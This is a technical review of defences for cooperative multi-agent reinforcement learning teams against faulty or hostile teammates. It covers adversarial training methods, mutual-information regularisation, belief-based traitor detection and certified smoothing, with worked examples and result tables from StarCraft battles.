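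The proof breaks the rule down into patterns, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of voters in some group said yes. The patterns have weights that add up to 1. *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions* (Cherniavsky and Rudra, 2005) describes two cases. If at least a tenth of the weight is on groups with $(\log n)/10$ or more members, the average influence is of order $(\log n)/n$. If not, an inequality about the patterns shows that some voter's influence is at least of order $n^{-33/40}$, which is larger than $(\log n)/n$ when $n$ is large.

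A rule called "tribes" comes as close to equal influence as the theorem allows. It divides the voters into small groups, and the result is yes if at least one group votes yes unanimously. The table compares three rules for 623 voters, whom the tribes rule divides into 89 groups of seven.

| Rule | Highest influence of one voter | Voters needed to secure a yes |
|---|---|---|
| One voter decides | 100% | 1 |
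| Majority | 3.2% | 50, for a yes 98% of the time |
| Tribes | 0.8% | 7 |

The tribes rule gives each voter about a quarter of the influence it has under majority rule, but any seven voters in the same tribe can force a yes. Spreading influence evenly among individuals can therefore make a small group more dangerous. Similarly, agents that back each other up look unimportant when considered one at a time.

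No rule avoids this problem entirely. According to *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025), rigging a majority vote among $n$ voters requires bribing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them, and bribing on the order of $n/\log n$ is enough under any rule. The share of voters to bribe therefore shrinks towards zero as the group grows, though slowly.

These results assume that the honest voters toss coins. Agents that observe something useful do much better. If 101 agents vote on which of two doors is correct, and each is independently right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that 100 of them split evenly is less than one in a billion billion. Even if 40 of the 101 always vote for the wrong door, the majority is right about 96 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the agents make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all run the same network.

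### Identical agents in different places

Uniform agents are built alike, but the mean-field argument also needs a value that is smooth in the proportions. Suppose 1,000 identical robots leave a depot through a single gate. If one jams in the gateway, it blocks every robot behind it. The robots are interchangeable, since any robot jammed there would have the same effect. The value is still not smooth, because moving 0.1 per cent of the team into the gateway can stop most deliveries.

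*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* answers the objection that a uniform team can't have especially vulnerable members. It argues that, in practice, agents start in different conditions, are in different local states and interact with only some of the others. In its maps, vulnerability varied with position among agents sharing a policy, which supports this argument.

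The $1/N$ argument for individual agents is weaker when each agent interacts with only a few others. If an agent responds to the average action of four neighbours, each neighbour has a weight of one quarter in that average, even in a team of 1,000. *Lipschitz games* (2011) studies games of this kind, and its result on approximate equilibria applies to them only if each player has enough neighbours relative to the total number of players.

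How much one agent's failure affects the team depends on how many agents respond to it. Suppose each agent's reward is the share of its neighbours that work. If everyone has four neighbours, one failure lowers four agents' rewards by 1/4 each, which lowers the average over 1,000 agents by 0.001. If 999 agents instead have the same single neighbour, its failure lowers the average by 0.999. However, *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022) shows that, under its assumptions, the average reward of a large team stays close to the mean-field model's prediction even when agents interact non-uniformly.

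When agents matter because of their position, importance also shifts from one agent to another, as it did in the football task. Each of the 1,000 robots is critical only while it is in the gateway, so reinforcing any one of them would achieve little. A second gateway would protect the team no matter which robot jams.

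## Training with bad teammates

A second gateway removes a team's dependence by changing the task. When the task can't change, *adversarial training* can at least let the team practise with failures. While the team learns, an attacker replaces some of its actions with harmful ones, and the team learns from whatever reward it still earns. The aim is to solve a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{V}}\; J(\pi,\nu)$$

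Here $\pi$ is the team's policy, $\nu$ is the attacker's policy, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of permitted attacks, such as all attacks that change at most eight actions per battle. The best team policy has the highest return under the attack that hurts it most.

In the two-door task, for example, an attacker that can take over one agent chooses agent 1. The policy "follow agent 1" then scores 0 and "use your own eyes" scores 3/4, so the team learns not to rely on agent 1, even though the objective has no term for reliance.

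Solving the inner problem exactly would require training a new attacker after every change to the team, so all the practical methods approximate it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL, 2017) set the pattern for them with single simulated robots. It trained each robot alongside an adversary that applied destabilising forces and gained whatever the robot lost. The robots did better than ordinarily trained ones even when no adversary was present.

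### Every teammate slightly hostile

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, applied the max-min idea to groups of agents. Their method, M3DDPG, extends MADDPG, in which each agent has its own critic that takes everyone's actions as input. Agent $i$ trains as if all the others were about to act against it, so the target for its critic becomes

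$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{a'_{-i}} Q_i\big(s', a'_i, a'_{-i}\big)$$

where $a'_i$ is the agent's own next action and $a'_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's. The actions are continuous, which makes the true minimum impractical to find. M3DDPG instead starts from the action that each other agent would normally take and moves it one small step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest:

$$\hat{a}_j = a_j - \alpha\,\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_i$$

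This needs only one extra gradient calculation per update. With a step size of $\alpha = 0$, the method is ordinary MADDPG, and larger steps give more protection but make learning harder. Li, Wu and colleagues found that steps proportional to the raw gradient could make learning very unstable, because gradient size changes during training. Dividing the gradient by its size usually helped. In some hard tasks, the resulting fixed-length step could still be too large for a small action, so they also give a version that scales the step to the action's size.

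A single gradient step can miss the worst case. Suppose the value of a team of cars falls a little if one car steers slightly right, rises a little if it steers slightly left, and collapses if it steers hard left and crashes. The step moves the car slightly right, so the training target never includes the crash. *ROMAX* (2021) points out that the step gives only an upper bound on the worst-case value, so the true worst case may be lower. It proposes convex relaxation instead, which replaces the hard minimisation with an easier one that has a guaranteed bound.

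M3DDPG also does not particularly discourage dependence on a few agents. As with the continuous version of ERNIE-A, many agents' small effects can add up to as much as one agent's large effect. For example, the value of one team of ten might rise by 10 for each unit of agent 1's action, while the value of another team of ten rises by 1 for each unit of any agent's action. With $\alpha = 0.01$, M3DDPG's steps lower the critics' values by 0.09 on average in both teams.

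The experiments used four games in which two or three cooperating agents faced one opponent. M3DDPG agents received higher rewards than MADDPG agents in all four, even against an opponent trained from scratch to disrupt them. The hostile agent was always outside the team, so these games don't test what happens when a teammate becomes malicious. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) reports that M3DDPG suits very competitive tasks but can be too pessimistic in cooperative ones. Researchers still use M3DDPG as a defence when testing attacks. *SAJA* (2025) adapts it to a single critic shared by all agents, with a step size of only 0.001.

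### Replacing part of the team

In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) present ARTS, a training scheme that makes some teammates fully hostile instead of making all of them slightly hostile. Each agent has two policies, one that works for the team and one that works against it. Before each episode, ARTS picks a fixed share of the agents at random and switches them to their hostile policies. The working agents learn from the team's reward $r$ while the hostile ones learn from $-r$. Eight agents can be split into four working and four hostile ones in 70 ways, and ARTS covers them all with sixteen policies, two per agent. ARTS also served as an early method of searching for vulnerable agents.

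The test was a simulated factory with a five-by-five grid of machines. Each agent had to visit machines to complete four tasks and then reach the exit. Agents moved mostly along conveyor belts with room for one agent at a time, so a hostile agent could do harm by standing in the way. In ordinarily trained teams, no more than half of the working agents finished on average when at least three quarters of the team was hostile. Agents that had trained with three quarters of their teammates hostile did much better. In one version with eight agents, more than 60 per cent of them finished even when half or more of the team was hostile.

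These agents were more resilient, but they did worse when everyone cooperated. They couldn't tell working teammates from hostile ones, so they tried to avoid everybody, and fewer of them finished when working alongside agents from ordinary teams.

The best share of opponents to train with also depends on the size of the team. In a later study of the same kind of factory, four agents did better on average if they had trained with no opponents than with half the team hostile, while the reverse was true for sixteen agents. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) therefore vary the share in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*. Their method, RADAR, draws a new share at random every ten episodes and alternates between training the working policies and training the hostile ones. Each side learns its team value with VDN, because VDN's plain sum of the agents'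 values works for any number of agents.

The published algorithm rounds the number of hostile agents up. A team of four therefore trains with one, two, three or four hostile agents equally often, and almost never with none. This may be one reason RADAR did slightly worse than ordinary methods in three of four settings when half the team consisted of unfamiliar but cooperative agents. Phan, Belzner and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra work of training with opponents.

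RADAR had the best worst-case performance in three of the four settings and was about level with ordinary methods in the fourth, a small predator–prey game. The tests probably favour RADAR, because fixed-share versions of it produced the hostile agents, though in separate training runs. Unexpectedly, ordinary teams had lower worst-case performance with sixteen agents than with four, while RADAR teams had higher. A larger team has more agents that could take over from a failed one, but they apparently have to learn to do so.

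M3DDPG came last in every setting. Phan, Belzner and colleagues suggest that if every agent assumes all the others are hostile, it gets too little useful reward to learn from. M3DDPG was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for continuous actions, while the agents in this comparison chose among a few discrete moves.

### A changing population of attackers

A team that always trains against the same attacker may learn to beat only that attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ROMANCE, a method that trains the team against a varied set of attackers and keeps replacing them. Each attacker may change at most $K$ individual actions per battle. At each step, it either does nothing or picks one agent and makes it take the action that agent estimates to have the lowest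 value, so the attacker has to learn only whom to attack and when.

ROMANCE trains a group of $n$ attackers by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{opt}(\phi_j) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{div}(\phi)$$

where $\phi_j$ is the network of attacker $j$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{opt}$ trains each attacker to lower the team's return, and $\mathcal{L}_{div}$ measures how differently the attackers choose their victims in the same situations. An attacker also pays a small price for attacking often, because otherwise it tends to use up its whole budget at the start of the battle.

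ROMANCE updates its collection of attackers through a simple form of evolution. It picks attackers, favouring those that do the most damage, and trains them further. It adds a newly trained attacker to the collection if that attacker behaves differently enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random. When the collection is full, it removes the oldest attacker. The team and the attackers take turns to learn, so the team keeps meeting new attacks without forgetting the older ones too quickly.

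The table shows the percentage of battles won on the 2s3z map against attackers from separate training runs. All attackers used in training had a budget of eight actions per battle. RAP is a version of RARL with several attackers but no mechanism to keep them varied.

| Training | No attack | 6 actions | 8 actions | 10 actions | 14 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 92.8 | 59.2 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
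| Random attacks | 98.0 | 69.3 | 48.3 | 25.5 | 10.0 |
| RARL | 96.4 | 72.7 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 18.6 |
| RAP | 98.1 | 81.7 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 14.0 |
| ROMANCE | 97.9 | 89.9 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 41.5 |

ROMANCE's advantage was largest when the attack exceeded the training budget. ROMANCE also had the highest average win rate against these attackers on all six maps, though its lead over RAP was statistically significant on only four. The attackers were new to every team, but ROMANCE trains with the same method that generated them. Variety mattered, since on another map the team became less robust when Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 or 0.01.

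In replays, when an attack drew one unit away from its group, an ordinary QMIX team continued its assault and suffered heavy losses, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for the unit to return. When an attack stopped the medical unit from healing, the ROMANCE team's healthy soldiers moved forward to cover a dying one. The team had learned to help its attacked members, and the Wolfpack attack exploits this behaviour.

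### Disturbing the helpers too

WALL, the defence in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains a team under the Wolfpack attack. It starts from a QMIX team that has already trained for a million steps without attacks, then trains it under attack for three million more. The loop works as follows:

1. The agents choose their actions, usually the ones with the highest individual values.
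2. A planning network predicts how much team value would be lost if an attack began now or at any of the next nineteen steps. The larger the predicted loss now, the more likely an attack is to begin.
3. If an attack begins, it follows the usual Wolfpack pattern, with one random victim in the first step and $m$ responding teammates in each of the next three.
4. At all other times, the agents carry out the actions they chose.
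5. After the battle, QMIX updates the team value function from what happened, including the attacks, and the planning network learns from the same experience.

In step 2, the chance of starting an attack at time $t$ is

$$P_t = \frac{e^{\Delta_t/T}}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} e^{\Delta_l/T}}$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the predicted loss from an attack starting at step $l$, and $T$ sets how strongly the attack favours the worst moments. If all twenty steps look equally harmful, the chance is 5 per cent. If starting now would cost one unit more than starting at any other step, it rises to 13 per cent at $T = 1$, 28 per cent at $T = 0.5$ and nearly 100 per cent at $T = 0.1$. The teams were most robust at 0.5. Lower settings exposed them to too few different moments, and higher ones often missed the moments that mattered.

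The number of responding agents to disturb, $m$, also has a best value. On the 8m map, where eight marines fight eight enemies, $m = 3$ produced the most robust team. With smaller values, much of the help still got through, so the team had less need to learn to cope without it. With $m = 4$, so many agents were disturbed that learning got worse. On the ten-unit MMM map, $m = 4$ worked best. Both values exceed the limit stated in the paper, which would allow at most 2 on 8m and 3 on MMM.

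Two attacks per battle worked best on 8m, while MMM teams benefited from four, the most that Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried. On both maps, three steps of follow-up worked better than one, two or four. Choosing the first victim at random also trained a more robust team than always choosing the most damaging one, even though random attacks were sometimes slightly weaker. As with ROMANCE, varied attacks seem to have helped more than slightly stronger ones.

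WALL teams won 93 per cent of their battles under Wolfpack on average, compared with 39 per cent for ordinary QMIX teams. Lee, Hwang and colleagues say that WALL avoids reliance on particular groups of agents. Their replays are consistent with this claim. On 8m, the undisturbed marines spread out to divide the enemy's fire, and healthier ones moved forward to guard the first victim. But the experiments measured wins, not each agent's influence, so they don't show whether the team depended less on any single agent. WALL teams may also have won more often because they learned to recover quickly from four-step disturbances.

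### Too narrow or too harsh

ROMANCE trains teams against a varied set of attackers, but all of them disturb one agent at a time. Under Wolfpack, which disturbs several agents, ROMANCE teams won only 59 per cent of their battles on average. A team's robustness to the attacks it trained with is therefore weak evidence that it will withstand other kinds.

Harsher training reduces this risk but can make a team too cautious. Suppose one plan earns 10, or 2 if an attack succeeds, and a safe plan always earns 3. A strict max-min team chooses the safe plan, even though the other plan earns more on average if attacks succeed less than 87.5 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues attribute RARL's weaker results without attacks to this kind of pessimism. On the 3m map, RARL won 86 per cent of battles without attacks, while ordinary QMIX won 98 per cent. Limiting the number of attacks makes training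 less pessimistic, as does penalising the attacker for each failure it causes, which is the approach Mguni and colleagues take.

Learning can also break down once the attackers become good enough. In the ARTS experiments, working agents whose teammates were all hostile during training improved slightly faster than the others at first, but got much worse after about 3,000 of the 5,000 episodes. RADAR's version with a single working agent also peaked and then declined, because the hostile agents learned to block that agent's way through the factory. The attackers from this ARTS setting were still very good at exposing weaknesses in other teams, so the strongest attackers are useful for testing a finished team, though a team that is still learning may need weaker ones.

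Some runs of adversarial training fail while others succeed. On the 3s_vs_3z map, teams trained with RARL won 81 per cent of battles when not under adversarial attack, with a margin of error of 27 points over five runs. An average can hide failed runs, so a developer would need to train several teams and test each one before choosing one to deploy.

The extra computation varies widely between methods. M3DDPG adds little, while ARTS and RADAR need a hostile policy for every agent. RADAR's computation still grows only in proportion to team size. ROMANCE trains and compares a population of attackers. WALL needs its planning network and a search for good attack settings, and these settings differed between the two maps that Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied in detail.

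### Practising failures or penalising influence

Adversarial training and ERNIE-A can both move a team away from plans that depend on one agent, but adversarial training does so without distorting the critic. In the earlier example of joint actions A and B, if an attacker forces the slip 10 per cent of the time, the team earns an average of 9.2 with A and 9.75 with B, so it learns to prefer B. The critic can still value a slip under A correctly, which it could not do under ERNIE-A.

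Training with failures also teaches the healthy agents what to do after one occurs. In the two-button task, the surviving agent learned to press both buttons only because its partner sometimes crashed during training. A penalty on the critic doesn't give agents this experience. And if only one robot has a gripper, training with failures lowers the team's reward but doesn't push the critic to underestimate how much that robot matters.

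The penalty's advantage is that it covers failures that don't occur during training. With $K = 1$, ERNIE-A checks every action of every agent at each joint action it is applied to, whereas adversarial training covers only the failures that occur. This limitation was the problem in Li and Dennis's explosive kitchen, where only the penalty, applied to the reward rather than the critic, prevented the danger. More frequent attacks would probably have helped, but they would also have made the agents more cautious.

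Both approaches have trouble with agents that back each other up. An attacker that disturbs one agent at a time can miss such a pair, just as the penalty can at $K = 1$. Replacing several agents at once can expose the pair, but ten agents form 45 pairs, so making a random pair hostile in each episode takes 45 episodes on average to reach a particular pair. WALL narrows the search by choosing agents that respond to the same disturbance, though two agents can back each other up without responding to the same teammate.

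The interaction-breaking framework of Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) combines the two ideas by using its measure of dependence to direct the attacks. As in other adversarial training, the team learns from real losses, but the attacks concentrate on the connections between its members.

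## Trusting teammates less, or working out whom to trust

Adversarial training prepares a team for the failures it meets in training. Changing how agents respond to one another can also make a team safer. Agents can depend less on everything they observe, including their teammates' behaviour, or they can keep relying on teammates but stop trusting any that seem hostile.

### A price on information

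In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make agents trust their teammates less by penalising mutual information, the measure that AMI adapts for its attack. Here it is $I(h;a)$, the number of bits by which knowing an agent's history $h$ reduces uncertainty about its next action $a$.

Suppose the left door is correct half the time in the two-door task. An agent that always copies agent 1 then goes left half the time, so its action has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the agent's history removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agent copies agent 1 nine times in ten and otherwise picks the other door, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If it always goes left or tosses a coin, the mutual information is 0.

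The method, called MIR3, subtracts this quantity from the team's reward:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the histories and actions of the whole team. The exact value is impractical to compute, so a separate network estimates an upper limit on it. The agents then learn from the reduced reward with any ordinary algorithm, and no attacker takes part in training.

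To save computation, Li, Xu and colleagues replace the agents' histories with the full state, and argue that the result is still an upper limit. This seems backwards. The agents compute their actions from their histories, so the state can't reveal more about those actions than the histories do.

The penalty pulls each agent towards its usual mix of actions. In StarCraft, advancing and shooting at the enemy are useful in most situations, so an agent can fall back on them when a teammate behaves strangely.

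### The link to worst-case robustness

Li, Xu and colleagues want a team that does well in normal operation and also, on average, under the worst attack by each possible group of hostile agents. A team of ten has 1,023 such groups, far too many to train against one by one. Their proof replaces this whole goal with the penalised reward from normal play, in four steps:

1. Treat a run of the task as exponentially more probable the more reward it earns. Maximising reward then becomes a matter of matching probabilities, and the goal gains a term for the randomness of the agents' actions.
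2. An attacker wants the opposite of what the team wants, so the actions it favours are the ones the team avoids. This allows the proof to write the attacker's action probabilities in terms of the team's own.
3. Assume that the attacks, taken together, make every history equally likely.
4. The remaining terms then combine into $-I(h;a)$, which gives a lower limit on the original goal.

The assumption in step 3 is unrealistic, as Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that MIR3 still helped in tests with one or two attackers, which violate the assumption. The proof also drops the reward earned under attack and several constants, so the penalised reward is not itself a guaranteed minimum.

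In the two-door task, an agent that reads the sign for itself also has a mutual information of 1 bit, because the sign is part of its history. Following agent 1 and reading the sign therefore have the same normal reward and the same penalty, although only following agent 1 leaves the team with nothing if agent 1 turns hostile. MIR3 limits how much information an agent uses, whether or not the source is reliable. It can help when relying on teammates takes more information than the task requires, as when a robot waits for a partner's move before doing a job it could start alone.

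### Marines, drones and small robots

The tests covered six SMAC battles, a simulated swarm of quadrotor drones, and ten wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. A single hostile unit made the standard battles unwinnable, so Li, Xu and colleagues gave the team an extra unit. In one battle, four marines, one of them hostile, faced three enemies. After training each team, the researchers fixed its policies and trained a new attacker against it for each agent in turn.

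MIR3 teams did better under attack than teams with earlier defences in all six battles, with both MADDPG and QMIX as the base algorithm. They also did better when two of the five marines were hostile. In replays, ordinary MADDPG marines followed the attacker forward without shooting and died, while MIR3 marines ignored it and kept concentrating their fire. In ten trials with real robots, MIR3's average reward was 14.29 per cent higher than the best rival's. The penalty increased training time by 3 to 55 per cent, depending on the task.

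MIR3 also performed better than rival methods under ordinary faults in two battles. In one of these tests, each agent had a 30 per cent chance of repeating its previous action at every step. The preprint *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) says that training directly against attackers may work better when a task has only one or a few possible threats.

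### The cooperation that may be lost

With a suitable $\lambda$, MIR3 did not reduce performance in normal operation and sometimes improved it slightly. But the margin for error in choosing $\lambda$ was small. In the battle Li, Xu and colleagues used to choose it, the best value was 0.0005, and at higher values both normal and robust performance collapsed because the agents could no longer use their histories.

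The penalty also affects some kinds of cooperation more than others. Suppose a delivery robot splits its time equally between two streets, choosing one according to where its teammates are. Its action carries 1 bit per step, or 2 bits for each step on the second street. Another robot keeps to its own round except for one step in a hundred, when it frees a stuck teammate. Its action carries only 0.081 bits per step, but about 8 bits per rescue. A rescue must therefore bring in about four times as much reward as a step on the second street to outweigh its penalty. MIR3 may thus discourage rare acts of help first, which would protect a team against attacks that exploit its helpers, like Wolfpack, but weaken its response to a real accident.

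### A belief about who is hostile

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, let agents keep cooperating closely with teammates they trust. At the start of each episode, chance gives every agent a hidden *type*, loyal or traitor, which it keeps until the episode ends. At most one agent is a traitor. Each loyal agent holds a belief about the types, $\theta$, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

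$$p(\theta \mid H) = \frac{p(H \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(H \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}$$

$H$ is the agent's history and $p(\theta)$ is the *prior*, the probability of each case before any evidence. In training, half of all episodes have no traitor, and in the other half each agent is the traitor equally often. In a team of four, each agent is the traitor in one out of eight episodes.

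Suppose agent 1 knows that it is loyal itself. It then starts with a belief of 0.125/0.875, or 14 per cent, that agent 4 is the traitor. Agent 4 now retreats, which a loyal agent does 10 per cent of the time and a traitor 80 per cent. The belief rises to

$$\frac{0.125 \times 0.8}{0.125 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.1}{0.175} \approx 57\%$$

where 0.75 is the combined prior of "no traitor", "agent 2" and "agent 3". A second retreat takes it to 91 per cent.

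Deployed agents can't do this calculation because they don't have their teammates' policies or the traitor's. Li, Guo and colleagues instead train a network with memory to predict the types from an agent's history, using the true types as labels, and give the prediction to the agent's policy as an input. The traitors learn at the same time but faster, so the team always faces a traitor that has nearly adapted to its latest policy.

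The team's policy should be the best one for its current belief, assuming the worst traitor of each type:

$$\pi_* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Game theorists call such a solution *ex interim* because it uses what players have learned during the game. An *ex ante* solution averages over the prior instead, and Li, Guo and colleagues classify most earlier defences as *ex ante*. They prove that an *ex interim* solution exists, though it may require random choices, and that over unlimited time it does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst traitor. The proof relies on the belief converging to the truth, so it gives no guarantee for a battle that ends before the agents have identified the traitor. The belief also can't converge to the truth if the traitor acts exactly like a loyal agent.

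The experiments used a two-player matching game, a foraging task with four agents, and the battle of four marines against three. Besides trained traitors, the teams faced random teammates, noisy observations and traitors trained against other teams. On average, the belief-based method earned 5.81 per cent more than earlier methods in the matching game, 5.88 per cent more in foraging and 25.45 per cent more in the battle. Against trained traitors, it did about as well as a version that knew each agent's true type.

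In a replay of a team trained against traitors but without beliefs, the traitor moved forward, and two half-healthy marines retreated as if it were coming to relieve them. Their retreat exposed a badly wounded marine, which died at once. When the team had beliefs, a healthy marine moved forward to shield the wounded ones.

Some of the gain may come from memory alone. In the published settings, the belief network has memory but the policy networks do not, so only the belief-based teams could use earlier events. Li, Guo and colleagues also made the foraging task easier by switching off collisions, so the traitor could not block anyone's way.

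Identifying unreliable agents doesn't guarantee a good response to them. In the later drone tests, Li, Xu and colleagues found that the belief-based method identified unreliable agents accurately but did worse than MIR3 under attack. They suggest there were too many possible situations for the method to be trained properly on each one.

### Learning with a traitor already inside

Both methods finish learning before deployment. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang study a team that has to learn while some of its members are already hostile. The same members stay hostile throughout and, as insiders, see the central controller's plan before they act. The controller observes the state and the reward, but never finds out who is hostile or which actions the agents actually took.

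Let $W(\pi)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ earns under the worst possible attack by this group, and let $v^*$ be the highest such value that any policy can reach. Over $K$ episodes, the *security regret* adds up how far each policy falls short:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^* - W(\pi_k)\big)$$

Sun and Wang prove that its expected value is at most of order

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K]$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The *response gap* $D_K$ is the extra damage that the hostile agents could have done but didn't. If they always do their worst, it is zero, and the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

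The response gap is unavoidable. For example, suppose the controller can send a delivery by the left or right road, and a hostile agent can block one of them but not the other. If the agent never blocks either road, the controller can't tell which one is safe, however long it learns. There are two possible cases, one where the left road is safe and one where the right is, and in at least one of them the controller's policies fall short by half a delivery per episode on average.

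The guarantee is far from practical. For four traffic lights with ten states and ten-step episodes, the full formula gives a useful limit only after about 360 billion episodes. The proof also assumes that the controller can solve a difficult optimisation problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang give no efficient method for doing so.

### A guaranteed minimum reward

For corrupted observations, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer a guarantee that a tester can compute for a particular trained team. They add random noise to the agents' observations, run the policies 10,000 times, and have each agent take the action it chose most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, this action can't change as long as an attacker alters the agent's observation by no more than

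$$d = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common action, $p_B$ is an upper limit on that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the safe distance is 0.128.

Each certificate rests on a statistical test that may be wrong. With four agents, 50 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, up to two false certificates can be expected per episode. Mu and colleagues therefore adjust each test for the agent's importance, which they measure, as COMA does, by the agent's advantage over its average alternative. They multiply the agent's p-value (the chance of getting such strong evidence by luck) by this importance, and then apply a standard correction for multiple tests. This makes the test stricter for agents whose actions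 affect the team more.

This weighting is flawed because importance depends on the units of reward. A p-value of 0.04 multiplied by an importance of 0.1 is 0.004, which passes at a threshold of 0.01. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the result to 0.04, which fails, although the task and the evidence are the same.

Mu and colleagues find a minimum for the team's total reward by searching a tree of possible episodes. Whenever an agent's action fails its test, the search follows both that action and the runner-up. The lowest total at the end of any branch is the certified reward. The table gives their results for $\sigma = 0.1$ alongside the reward under an actual attack.

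| Game and agents | Method | Safe change in observations | Certified reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, 2 | VDN | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, 2 | QMIX | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch, 4 | VDN | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Switch, 4 | QMIX | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The certified rewards are close to the rewards under attack, so the method is not overly cautious here. But for a team that performs poorly, such as the QMIX team in Switch, certification only confirms the poor performance. In Checkers, one of the two VDN agents tolerated much larger changes than the other. Mu and colleagues suspect that VDN let one agent learn a lazier strategy.

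None of this limits a traitor, which can ignore its observations and take any action. If a traitor chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps, the search would have to follow as many as $10^{20}$ branches to cover everything it could do.

### A traitor that waits

A traitor can exploit other agents' beliefs by behaving well at first. In the earlier example, a loyal agent avoids retreating 90 per cent of the time and a traitor only 20 per cent, so each step without a retreat makes agent 4 look more loyal. After five such steps, agent 1's belief that agent 4 is the traitor falls from 14 per cent to 0.009 per cent. It then takes five retreats for that belief to pass 50 per cent, compared with one if agent 4 had not behaved well first.

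Agents can learn this kind of deception. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains agents for hidden-role games, such as Avalon, by having them predict how their actions will change other players' beliefs several steps ahead. An agent trained this way can learn to hide its role when doing so helps it. Li, Guo and colleagues' results suggest that their teams can withstand some deception, since each test traitor trained against the finished team and its belief network. But their tasks are short, so a traitor has little time to build trust.

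MIR3 agents keep no running estimate of anyone's loyalty, so a traitor can't gain extra trust through good behaviour in the same way. The online method doesn't depend on trust either, but it has nothing to learn from while a traitor waits. Sun and Wang do prove that, whatever the traitor does, the team's actual total return over all episodes falls short of $Kv^*$ by at most about $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ on average. But the team may earn more than $v^*$ while the traitor waits, and in the total this surplus can hide heavy losses that come later.

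### An honest agent that looks odd

Beliefs about teammates can also lead a team to distrust a loyal member. If agent 4 retreats once because its armour is damaged, agent 1 puts the chance of treachery at 57 per cent. That figure depends on the prior that half of all episodes have a traitor. If only one episode in a hundred has one, the correct figure is 2 per cent. A belief network that learned from the training prior would raise far too many false alarms after deployment, unless the developer adjusted it. But two steps without a retreat bring the belief down from 57 to 6 per cent, so an agent with a brief fault regains its teammates' trust, while one with a permanent fault may not.

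MIR3 doesn't try to identify which agents are faulty or malicious. Its agents should react less to a teammate's strange move, which helps if the move is a mistake. But if the teammate is retreating from an enemy that only it can see, the others may miss the warning.

Smoothing can prevent some of these misunderstandings. If a loyal agent's sensor error is smaller than the certified distance, the agent takes the same action as it would with a perfect sensor, so its teammates have no reason to suspect it.

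## How the defences compare in tests

Researchers usually test a new defence on tasks and attacks of their own choosing, so nobody can rank the defences by comparing win rates from different papers. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests seven kinds of QMIX team, all trained for the same number of steps, on the same six StarCraft maps. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over the six maps and five training runs. "Random disturbances" means training under the random attack in the table.

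| Training | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random disturbances | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

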